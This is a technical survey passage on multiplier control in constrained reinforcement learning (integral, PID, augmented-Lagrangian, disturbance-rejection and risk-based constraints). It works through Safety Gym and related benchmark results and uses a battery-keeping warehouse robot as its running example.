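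Raising $K_I$ to 0.04 halves both the height and the length of the swing, because the multiplier stops the cost rising sooner. Lowering $K_I$ can also remove the swings, but only if there is friction, meaning that the upward push on the cost weakens as the excess grows. If the push weakens by 0.1 for every step of excess, the cost returns to its limit without falling below it as long as $K_I$ is at most 0.0025. The convergence proofs in the previous section require a slow multiplier for a related reason. However, a slower multiplier makes the violation last longer. At $K_I=0.0025$ the cost stays noticeably above its limit for about 100 updates, while at 0.01 it returns to the limit after 36 updates and then falls about 2 steps below it.

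### Adding the present and the trend

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral controller with a PID controller, which is standard in industry. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The designer chooses three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, and each update goes as follows:

1. Measure the average cost $J_C$ and compute the excess, $\Delta=J_C-d$.
2. Compute how much the cost has risen since the last update, $\partial=(J_C-J_{C,\text{prev}})_+$. A fall counts as zero.
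3. Add the excess to the running sum, $I\leftarrow(I+\Delta)_+$, which can't go below zero.
4. Set the multiplier to $\lambda=(K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial)_+$.
5. Store $J_C$ as $J_{C,\text{prev}}$ for the next update.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 31 to 35, and the running sum was 40 before this update. With gains of $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_D=0.05$, the multiplier is $1+0.5+0.2=1.7$. If the cost then drops to 20, the proportional term becomes $-0.5$, the integral term becomes 0.45, and the multiplier falls to zero. With the integral term alone, the multiplier would have been too low during the violation, at 0.5, and still too high after it, at 0.45.

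In the oscillator equation, the proportional term changes the friction from $A$ to $A+K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The added friction can't be negative, and it acts only on policy changes that affect the cost. In the frictionless example with $K_I=0.01$, a proportional gain of 0.2 lowers the peak excess from 20 steps to about 7. The cost then returns to its limit without going below it, and the multiplier peaks at about 2.3 instead of 4.

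The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still climbing, sometimes before the cost reaches the limit. In the same example, $K_D=0.5$ on its own cuts the first peak from 20 steps to about 16. The derivative term is also the most sensitive to noise, since a cost estimated from a few episodes fluctuates even when the policy hardly changes. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed the costs and compared values 15 updates apart.

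The integral term is still necessary. Without it, a proportional term with a gain of 0.2 can hold the multiplier at 2 only if the cost stays permanently 10 steps above its limit. Keeping the running sum also preserves the previous section's bound on average violation.

### Tests with simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested this controller in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move to goals or press buttons among hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and touching a hazard adds to the cost. The experiments therefore tested how well the controller limits accidents and did not include homeostatic needs.

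With the ordinary multiplier, most of the environments showed oscillations or an overshoot that settled slowly. On a goal task for the four-legged robot, with a limit of 50, increasing $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude made the swings shorter and lower until they disappeared, as expected from the oscillator model, but it also reduced the return.

They traced this loss to the multiplier. On a button task with $K_I=0.1$, the multiplier jumped between values so low that the robot learned only from reward and values so high that it learned only from cost. With $K_I=0.001$ and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady, and the robot could learn from reward at every update.

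On the goal task, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for $K_I$ below 0.1, so the designer can choose $K_I$ from a range of about a thousandfold. The researchers also added up the excess cost over training, without letting policies below the cost limit offset those above it. In all four environments tested this way, proportional control lowered this total for $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. Each result averages four runs.

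The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained with the plain and proportional-integral controllers, and it made the cost approach its limit more slowly. When the researchers raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training a point robot, the cost rose gradually to the new level without overshooting. This gradual change would be useful when a person has to watch the robot and intervene.

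The right gains depend on the scale of the reward, because the correct multiplier grows with it. If each parcel earns 10 instead of 1, all the gains are ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient:

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R-u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C,\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

With rescaling, reward and cost have equal influence on the policy at $\lambda=1$, whatever their units. The researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a point-robot task, and the three learning curves differed greatly without rescaling but were nearly identical with it. This could help a robot whose deliveries vary in value, since higher rewards in a busy season would otherwise weaken its controller.

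### A quadratic penalty

A much older method, the augmented Lagrangian, adds friction through a penalty on the square of the violation. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, use it in the form

$$L_A(s,a,\lambda)=-Q(s,a)+\frac{\big[\lambda+\rho\,(Q_C(s,a)-d)\big]_+^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho}$$

Here $Q$ and $Q_C$ are the return and the cost that the critics predict after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy favours actions with a low $L_A$. Differentiating $L_A$ with respect to $Q_C$ gives the weight on cost, $[\lambda+\rho(Q_C-d)]_+$. If $\lambda=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and the predicted cost is 10 above the limit, the weight is 2. The penalty works much like the proportional term in a PID controller, except that the extra weight enters through the policy's objective and the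 stored multiplier doesn't change. Stooke and colleagues had noted the similarity, but they prefer PID because the penalty also adds a term $\rho\,g\nabla^2 g$, which can reduce damping when the curvature of the cost makes the term negative.

Cheng and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps by following the gradient of the Lagrangian. Swings in the multiplier distort every step. In their experiments, the quadratic penalty gave a steadier multiplier and brought the cost within its limit much sooner. The multiplier ended at zero, which suggests that the penalty was keeping the cost down almost by itself.

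The same penalty did not consistently improve soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that draws actions from a bell-shaped distribution. The paper attributes this to the distribution being too simple to follow the objective's complicated shape near the constraint. If so, extra damping helps only when the policy can respond to it properly.

Cheng and colleagues also state that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, which is doubtful when the limit applies to an average. At the best multiplier, the augmented and ordinary Lagrangians differ by $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(Q_C-d)^2$ wherever the effective multiplier is positive, so they agree only for actions whose predicted cost equals the limit. A robot that begins one shift in fifty with an almost flat battery could meet its average limit and still incur a large penalty on those shifts. Applying the penalty to the policy's average cost would avoid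 this.

### Estimating and cancelling disturbances

The cost can also drift because the policy discovers new ways to earn reward, or because a batch of episodes is unlucky. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat all such influences as a single disturbance. Their method, based on active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), uses a small running calculation called an observer to estimate the disturbance from recent changes in the cost, then adjusts the multiplier to cancel it.

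The method also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target $r(t)$, which starts at the present cost and approaches the limit smoothly:

$$\ddot r=-2c_r\,\dot r-c_r^2\,(r-d)$$

For example, suppose the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and $c_r=0.1$. The target is then about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. This avoids a violent correction at the start, though it tolerates some early violation on purpose. With $k_p$ and $k_d$ as gains and $\omega$ as the speed of the observer, the multiplier is

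$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)(J_C-r)+(k_d+\omega)(\dot J_C-\dot r)+\omega k_p\!\int(J_C-r)\,dt-\ddot r$$

The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control around the moving target. With a fixed target and a constant $\omega$, the method is a PID controller. Its other novelty is setting $\omega$ automatically from how sharply the cost has been changing.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduces safety violations by up to 74% compared with the PID controller. This figure comes from a task in which a simulated racing car drives to a goal, with PPO as the learning algorithm. The share of training episodes over the limit fell from 79.25% to 20.43% at the most favourable of three values of $k_p$. In the main comparison, with five runs per method, the reduction on the same task was about 35%.

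| Task and learning algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car to goal, PPO, best $k_p$ | 84.4% | 79.3% | 20.4% |
| Racing car to goal, PPO, five runs | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
| Racing car pushing a box, PPO, five runs | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% |
| Car pressing buttons, PPO, five runs | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% |
| Car pressing buttons, TD3, five runs | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

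The results for TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience, show that a better controller can't help a learner that never finds an acceptable policy. For the PPO agent on the first task, removing the moving target raised the share from 33% to 65%, and removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%, so both parts contribute.

The improvement comes partly from caution and partly from smaller swings. At the most favourable setting, the average cost was 15.4, below the limit of 25. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, disturbance rejection cut violating episodes from 39.3% to 0.9% with TRPO, a close relative of PPO. The average cost was only 12.0, and the return was a quarter lower than with PID. A warehouse robot with such a controller would run low less often, but it would also make fewer deliveries than its limit permits.

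### Matching the policy's step to the multiplier

The remedies so far change how the multiplier responds to violations. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts the policy's learning rate to the multiplier. As the multiplier grows, the same change in the policy has a larger effect on the Lagrangian, so a step size that worked before may overshoot. In tests with a simulated car, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was fixed at 1, but worse when it was fixed at 5.

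Chen and colleagues derive two rules under the assumption that the Lagrangian has a single smooth valley, which they admit is generally false in reinforcement learning. In practice the learning rate is

$$\frac{0.001}{\lambda+3}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.015}{(\lambda+6)^2}$$

When the multiplier rises from 0 to 5, the first rule lowers the learning rate from about 0.00033 to 0.00013, and the second lowers it from about 0.00042 to 0.00012. PPO-Lagrangian divides the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$ for a similar purpose. But optimizers such as Adam largely undo changes in the size of the gradient, so changing the learning rate directly is more reliable.

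All the experiments used a PID controller for the multiplier, so they measure what adaptive rates add to PID control. On the car task, Chen and colleagues scaled the learning rates from a fifth to four times their usual values and did five runs at each of eight settings.

| Learning rate | Mean return | Standard deviation across settings | Mean cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41.5 | 8.99 |
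| First adaptive rule | 529 | 15.7 | 10.99 |
| Second adaptive rule | 531 | 14.9 | 9.94 |

Adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning, but they didn't make the car safer. The constant rate had the lowest mean cost, and the first rule was slightly over the limit on average. Much of the difference in spread comes from the smallest constant rate, at which the car probably learned too slowly. Without that setting, the constant rate's standard deviation falls to about 19.

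### A multiplier that settled

An ordinary integral multiplier doesn't always oscillate. *RAST-MoE-RL* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to match passengers with drivers in a simulation based on San Francisco trip data from 2019. In each zone, the agent decides whether to match waiting passengers now or hold them in the hope of a better match. The constraint is that at most 5% of requests should be late. The multiplier's update has no proportional or derivative term, yet the researchers report that it adjusted smoothly without oscillation, both at this tolerance and at 2.5% and 7.5%.

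The setup differed from Safety Gym in several ways. The multiplier changed at every simulation step, using the current share of late requests, whereas Stooke and colleagues updated it once per batch of experience. A share taken over many requests is also less noisy than the total cost of a few episodes. More importantly, the main reward already penalized waiting, so improving the reward usually reduced lateness too. In the oscillator, this corresponds to a weak upward push on the cost. Rewarding a robot only for deliveries pushes it much harder toward neglecting its battery.

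The constraint may also have been slack much of the time. Tripling the tolerance from 2.5% to 7.5% raised the average wait for a match only from 188 to 193 seconds and reduced the wait for pickup only from 538 to 531. Loosening a binding constraint would normally have a clearer effect. The study didn't vary these factors separately, so its results don't show which of them kept the multiplier steady.

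### Two loops in a homeostatic agent

A homeostatic agent has a second loop that can oscillate. The robot's battery drains while it works and fills while it charges, completing a cycle perhaps every 300 steps. The multiplier changes between policy updates. If each update uses 20,000 steps, the multiplier's 63-update cycle in the earlier example lasts about 1.26 million steps, or more than 1,200 shifts.

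The battery level normally rises and falls, which is harmless within the tolerance band and continues after training ends. When the multiplier oscillates, the robot often runs low on charge for a long stretch of training, then hardly leaves the dock for another long stretch. This oscillation stops when the designer freezes the multiplier.

In ordinary training the two loops barely interact, because each update averages over dozens of battery cycles and every shift starts fresh. They can interact if an agent learns continuously over one life. The rest of this argument is inference from the equations. The Safety Gym experiments can't test it because their robots start again every 1,000 steps.

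If the multiplier changes faster than the battery completes a cycle, it follows the battery's normal rhythm, even when the policy is already good. With an update every 100 steps, for example, the measured cost would be high while the robot was returning to the dock with a low battery and zero while the battery was full. Averaging the cost over several complete cycles avoids this, but the multiplier then reacts later.

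A slow body causes a different problem. Suppose the measured excess follows a change in behaviour with a time constant of $b$ updates, as it might if a large motor takes a long time to warm up. Let $a$ be the friction, which was 0.1 in the earlier example. Adding this lag to the equations for the excess and the multiplier, and applying a standard stability test, shows that swings die out only if

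$$K_I\,b<(1+ab)(a+K_P)$$

With no lag, the multiplier settles for any positive $K_I$. With $a=0.1$, $b=20$ and no proportional term, $K_I$ must be below 0.015, so the multiplier settles at a gain of 0.01 but swings more and more widely at 0.04. A proportional gain of 0.2 raises the bound to 0.045. Raising $K_I$, which removed the swings in Safety Gym, could therefore make them worse in an agent whose body responds slowly.

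A swing would also matter more to an agent with only one life. In a simulator, a bad phase wastes some training time, and the next episode begins with a full battery. Without that reset, a long enough phase of neglect would kill the agent. Yoshida's simulated forager starves after 20 steps without food, so a multiplier that took longer than that to rise would be useless to it, however well damped.

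Giving the policy the multiplier as an input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, would shorten the delay because the agent wouldn't have to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier changed. The agent would still have to wait for the multiplier to change in response to a violation.

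## Constraint violation measured on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Most evidence on how closely trained agents keep to their limits comes from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to the Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues used. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or circles a point. In its velocity tasks, a legged robot runs forward. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the robot incurs costs when it touches or moves hazards, leaves a safe region or breaks a speed limit. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25.

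Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained 2,480 agents on eight of these tasks. They used 2,000 agents to test fixed multipliers, training ten per task at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. They used the other 480 to compare three ways of setting the multiplier, at two cost limits per task.

### What a tighter limit costs

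Plotting the return of the fixed-multiplier policies against their cost gives a return-cost frontier, which shows roughly the best return available at each cost. It is a measured version of the curve that Paternain and colleagues used in their proof. Making the agent slightly safer by lowering the cost limit reduces return a lot where the frontier is steep and very little where it is flat.

Tightening the cost limit reduces return much more on some tasks than on others. On PointGoal1, where a robot moves to goals among hazards, agents trained with the ordinary multiplier rule earned a return of 22.8 at a cost limit of 25 and only 6.6 at a limit of 10. Return fell by 71%, or about one unit for each unit of cost avoided. On HopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must respect a speed limit, agents earned about 1,683 at cost limits of both 25 and 400, although they broke the speed limit in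 about 25 steps per episode under the tighter cost limit and 358 under the looser one.

Spoor and colleagues found that the hopper's frontier is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that. The true frontier can't have this shape, because it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Some of the trained agents therefore fell short of the best policy for their cost, so a measured frontier is best read as a lower bound on the true one. Smoothing the data may also have distorted the curve.

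Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian agents at limits of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with eight tasks. As expected, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising the limit to 35 increased it.

A designer could use a rough frontier to choose the limit for a need. It would show whether halving the time a warehouse robot spends with a low battery reduces deliveries by one a day or by twenty. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per frontier, at about 23 processor core-hours each, but a designer who only wants to avoid the steepest stretch could manage with far fewer runs.

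### Where the costs ended up

At set limits, Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed multiplier taken from the earlier results, the ordinary rule that adds up violations, and a PID controller. They measured cost over the last 5% of training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across ten runs for some tasks.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 8.49 ± 4.84 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 27.47 ± 2.13 |
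| PointGoal1, 25 | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 4.75 ± 3.93 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |
| HopperVelocity, 25 | 6.31 ± 6.25 | 24.54 ± 6.23 | 26.56 ± 15.69 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity, 25 | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 16.76 ± 28.28 |

Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the mean cost was within the limit 12 times with the ordinary rule and 9 times with each of the other two methods. These counts don't reflect the size of the violations. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit, two of them by only about 2%. The ordinary rule's largest violation was 11% over its limit, while the PID controller's was 175% over.

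Small violations are common even when the Lagrange multiplier works well. When the constraint binds, the cost is at its limit, so small errors will push it slightly over about half the time.

On PointCircle1, by contrast, the fixed multiplier made the cost too low. Spoor and colleagues chose a multiplier of 0.8, expecting a cost of 25, but the agents ended at 4.75. They attribute the error to smoothing. If the cost drops suddenly near that multiplier, as it does for the work-or-rest agent, smoothing turns the drop into a gentle slope. A multiplier chosen from that slope can then correspond to a cost that no fixed multiplier produces.

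### Why single runs break the limit

Individual runs can break the limit even when the mean is below it. On HalfCheetahVelocity, the PID runs averaged 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28. If all ten had ended between 0 and the limit of 25, the standard deviation could have been at most about 12, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. For example, nine runs near 7 and one near 100 would give roughly the reported figures.

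The ordinary rule's results on HopperVelocity varied less, with a mean of 24.54 and a standard deviation of 6.23. If the runs follow a bell curve, about 47% of them still exceed 25. A designer who trains and deploys one agent gets the result of a single run, not the average of ten. Each run's cost is also an average over many episodes, so individual episodes vary more than these figures suggest.

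### Does PID control help?

Spoor and colleagues conclude that no way of setting the multiplier is consistently best. Among the methods whose mean cost met the limit, the ordinary rule gave the highest return in 7 of the 16 combinations, PID in 6 and the fixed multiplier in 2, while in the remaining combination no method met the limit. These results seem to conflict with the 2020 experiments, in which PID control damped the oscillations.

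The difference in gains probably explains much of the conflict. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero. The proportional gains that damped oscillation in 2020 were 0.25 and 1. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the PID agents ended about 17 over the limit. At that excess, the proportional term adds less than 0.002 to the multiplier, and the integral term grows by less than 0.002 per update. The multiplier was therefore still rising very slowly when training stopped. The ordinary rule's step size was 0.035, 350 times the PID controller's integral gain.

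Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting, which they describe as the most used in practice. Their results are a good reason to check those gains before using them, but provide little evidence about how a well-tuned controller would perform.

When Tomilin and colleagues varied the gains, a proportional gain of 1 left the cost at 28.3 on their goal task, while gains of 10 and 30 brought it to 25.1. They apply the gain to the cost per step, so a gain of 10 corresponds to 0.01 per unit of episode cost in a 1,000-step episode, which is still a hundred times the value that Spoor and colleagues used. Lowering the gain made less difference on two other tasks, and each result averages only three runs.

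PID also does well on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents play a first-person video game from images. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists archived results for 18 combinations of task and difficulty. PID earned more reward than the ordinary rule in all 18 and had a lower mean cost in 16. It stayed within the cost limit in 9, compared with 3 for the ordinary rule, and never exceeded the limit by more than 5%. Most of these results also average only three runs, but they consistently favor PID.

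Settings unrelated to the multiplier can matter more than the choice of rule. One example is PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task where the robot pushes a block, reward rose from 25 to 81 with the ordinary rule and from 31 to 81 with PID, while the cost stayed close to its limit in both cases.

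### Violations during training

Agents can violate a constraint often during training and still meet it on average at the end. Yu and colleagues logged PPO-Lagrangian agents throughout training on the velocity tasks for the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. The cost exceeded its limit of 25 in 38.7% of logged updates for Ant and 41.7% for Walker2d. In separate runs with the same algorithm, the mean final costs were 22.46 for Ant and 13.49 for Walker2d, so a table of final results would show no violation on average.

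The violations also came in long stretches. Ant's cost crossed the limit in 5.2% of the intervals between the 500 logged updates, which gives about 13 periods above the limit, each lasting around 15 updates. The slow oscillations of an ordinary multiplier would produce this pattern.

Tomilin and colleagues measure violation over a whole training run. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps and training lasts $T$ steps, their measure is

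$$\frac{1}{dT}\int_0^T\big(\hat C(t)-d\big)_+\,dt$$

A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. Periods below the limit don't cancel periods above it. For example, the warehouse robot's low-battery steps swung between 5 and 45 and averaged exactly 25, but its score is about 0.25. The scores calculated from Yu and colleagues' logs are about 0.13 for Ant and 0.20 for Walker2d.

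On the easiest level of their tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that PID control violated the limit less than the ordinary multiplier wherever either of them broke it, which agrees with the 2020 results. On their humanoid speed-limit task, all four constrained methods they tracked met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, so final costs can be misleading. One of those three, P3O, which raises a penalty whenever the cost is too high, had an average excess larger than the limit itself.

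On two other tasks, no method ever broke the limit. An agent trained without a constraint also ended within the limit, so the constraint was slack and the tasks couldn't test how well a method enforces one.

### Limits of zero and rare bad episodes

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, tested seven constrained methods on a range of simulated robots with a cost limit of zero, the strictest possible. Lagrangian methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a CPO variant reduced costs but struggled to reach zero violations. Lagrangian methods also lost much of their reward on robots with many joints, possibly in part because the multiplier can't fall when the limit is zero.

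An agent can meet a mean cost limit above zero and still have rare disasters. Suppose a warehouse robot's battery is low for all 1,000 steps of one shift in forty and is never low otherwise. Its mean cost is 25 per shift, the same as if its battery were low for 25 steps of every shift.

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) treat the total cost of training and the frequency of very costly episodes as separate problems. At each update, their method first finds a small change to the policy that would make it worse. It then computes the gradient at this worse policy and applies it to the original one. This makes learning more cautious about actions the agent rarely takes.

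The simplified example draws actions from a bell curve. The method makes the update about 30% larger than usual for a harmful action three standard deviations from the mean, and about 24% smaller for a helpful action equally far out.

Mani and colleagues added the method to several algorithms, including a Lagrangian one with PID control, and tested it on Ant and Walker2d, counting each fall as a violation. The original algorithms also reduced the average cost, but only the modified versions consistently reduced the cost of the worst episodes. This improvement appeared at the 95th percentile for Ant but only at the 80th for Walker2d, whose 95th percentile stayed near one fall per episode. At least roughly one Walker2d episode in twenty therefore still ended in a fall.

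### Training to a stricter limit

Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train to a stricter limit than the one they need. If the standard deviation stayed at 6.23, the mean would have to be about 14.8 for 95% of the HopperVelocity runs to end below 25, so the designer would train with a limit of about 15.

On PointGoal1, the runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.56, so lowering the mean cost from 25.5 to 24.1 would be enough. If each unit of cost reduction lowered the return by one unit, the return would fall by about 6%.

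These estimates assume that the spread stays the same when the limit changes, which is doubtful. On PointGoal1, the ordinary rule's standard deviation was 0.56 at a limit of 25 but 2.46 at a limit of 10. The estimates also assume a normal distribution. A margin of 10 would not have kept a HalfCheetah run that ended near 100 within the limit.

Yu and colleagues come closest to testing a safety margin below the limit. They recompute the multiplier after each batch of episodes instead of adding up past violations. One version starts to penalize cost when a weighted average of episode costs passes the limit, and another starts at half the limit. For Ant, starting earlier cut the share of updates above the limit from 52.9% to 24.8% and lowered the return by only about 2%. For a simulated swimmer, the share fell only from 77.9% to 74.1%, but the swimmer's two versions also differed in how strongly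 the multiplier responded, so this change can't be attributed to the earlier start alone.

The paper's preferred method adjusts the starting point to the current cost. If every episode has the same cost, it also starts at half the limit. With this method, 6.7% of updates on Ant were above the limit, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian, and the return was almost the same. On Ant at least, a margin seems to reduce the return very little.

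If training happens in a simulator, the designer can avoid a large margin by training several agents, measuring each on new episodes and deploying one that meets the limit. This doesn't help when training on the real machine, because every violation during training counts.

### From hazards to homeostatic needs

Some benchmark costs have the same mathematical form as the cost of a need. In one CRAX task, a humanoid must keep its height below a ceiling, and the cost grows with the distance above it. This is the one-sided cost $(h_t-u)_+$ with height as the variable. In another task, a robot that circles a point incurs a cost when it goes too far to either side, so its position has a tolerance band. The multiplier also follows the same mathematics, so a designer should expect a binding need to end near its limit, with some runs above it.

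However, most of the costs are one-sided, and none of the tasks in Spoor and colleagues' study has an internal store that runs down, so an agent can meet its limit by doing very little. On PointButton1, the ordinary rule met a limit of 10 with a return of only 0.47, compared with 5.59 at a limit of 25. Doing almost none of the task is safe by the benchmark's measure, but it wouldn't keep a battery charged. Low costs at tight limits therefore probably overstate how well the same training would protect a need.

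GUARD's "ghost" hazards are closer to a need in this respect, because they move slowly towards the robot and standing still isn't safe for long. An unconstrained agent incurred more cost with ghosts than with fixed hazards, whichever robot it controlled. Most constrained methods still incurred less cost than that agent, but its higher cost made this easier to achieve. Unlike charging, avoiding a ghost doesn't require the robot to travel to a particular place and stay there.

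The meaning of a cost limit of 25 also depends on whether costs are discounted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the limit to a discounted total, which allows a cost of 0.25 per step at $\gamma=0.99$. The same limit on an undiscounted total over 1,000 steps allows only 0.025 per step. Anyone who borrows a benchmark limit for a homeostatic need has to check which total it refers to.

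Costs are also harder to estimate when they come in long runs. Suppose one robot touches hazards 25 times per episode on average, for one step each time, and another has an average of one low-battery period per shift, lasting 25 steps. If these events occur independently, the standard deviation of the cost is 5 per episode for the first robot and 25 per shift for the second. Averaging over 20 episodes or shifts before each multiplier update gives a typical error of about 1.1 for the hazards and 5.6 for the battery. The second robot would need 25 times as many shifts per update to get an equally accurate estimate, and its multiplier would respond much more slowly to a real violation.

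## Bounds that must hold at every moment

A limit on expected cost suits a need that can occasionally go unmet much better than one whose failure is fatal. Suppose a warehouse robot is beyond repair once its battery runs flat, and the designer limits the probability of this to 1% per shift. A robot that works 300 shifts a year has only about a 5% chance of surviving the year. Raising that chance to 95% would take a limit of about 0.017%, or one shift in roughly 6,000, and the learner would need many thousands of shifts to check whether it was meeting the limit. Stricter formulations apply the bound to the worst episodes, every episode or every state.

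### Limiting the worst episodes

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. A chance constraint limits how often this total exceeds $d$:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$$

It ignores how far the bad episodes go over. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big[\nu+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\,(C-\nu)_+\Big]$$

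The best $\nu$ is the cost that only a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100. If the CVaR is at most $d$, no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes can exceed $d$, so a limit on CVaR also enforces a chance constraint and is somewhat stricter.

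Primal-dual learning can handle CVaR by learning $\nu$ along with the policy and the multiplier, but it needs a lot of data. Only episodes whose total cost exceeds $\nu$ contribute to the second term, so at $\alpha=0.01$ about one episode in a hundred helps estimate the tail.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail directly. They use an inequality that needs only the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost:

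$$\Pr(C\ge d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-m)^2}\qquad\text{for } m<d$$

If the number of low-battery steps in a robot's shift has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, at most 5.9% of shifts can reach 25 such steps, whatever the distribution. The figure would be about 0.003% for a normal distribution, so this bound can be very conservative.

Tetteh and Fleming tested how well ordinary limits control the cost of individual episodes by running 100 new episodes with each trained agent. On PointGoal1, with the usual limit of 25, three common algorithms had mean costs of 47 to 52, and the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 110 to 134. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) had a mean cost of only 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. The high means are surprising because Spoor and colleagues measured about 25 on the same task. This may be because Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness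 from the policies before testing them, and a constrained policy may need that randomness to meet its limit.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within its limit with probability one. Because costs can't be negative, an episode's total stays within $d$ exactly when the running total never exceeds $d$. Their method, whose name comes from "safety augmented", therefore adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and replaces the reward once the budget is overspent. Without discounting of costs, as in their experiments, the rules are

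$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-C(s_t,a_t),\qquad \tilde R_t=\begin{cases}R_t & z_t\ge0\\ -n & z_t<0\end{cases}$$

The new problem has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can train on it. In theory $n$ should be infinite, but in practice it has to be finite, and larger values aren't always better. When the researchers trained an agent to balance a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violating episodes, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

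When the pendulum agent didn't receive its remaining budget as an input, it used less than it was allowed and did its task worse. An agent that received this input and was trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 could work under different budgets without retraining.

On Car Goal, a simulated car drives to a goal past a hazard. The researchers recorded these results during training:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 99% quantile of cost |
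|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Ordinary multiplier (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 73.00 |
| CVaR constraint, worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39.00 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the unconstrained agent's average cost, which was about 20. All the methods therefore met the limit on average, and the ordinary multiplier had almost nothing to correct. But the 99% cost quantiles for both multipliers were more than three times the limit.

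Sauté had no cost in about 99% of episodes and lost about 3% of the return. It did not quite meet the limit with probability one, because a mean cost of 0.22 spread over at most 1% of episodes comes to about 22 per costly episode, so some of them must have exceeded the limit. The test was also fairly easy, since the hazard stayed in one place and the researchers tuned Sauté's settings for this task but left the ordinary multiplier at its defaults.

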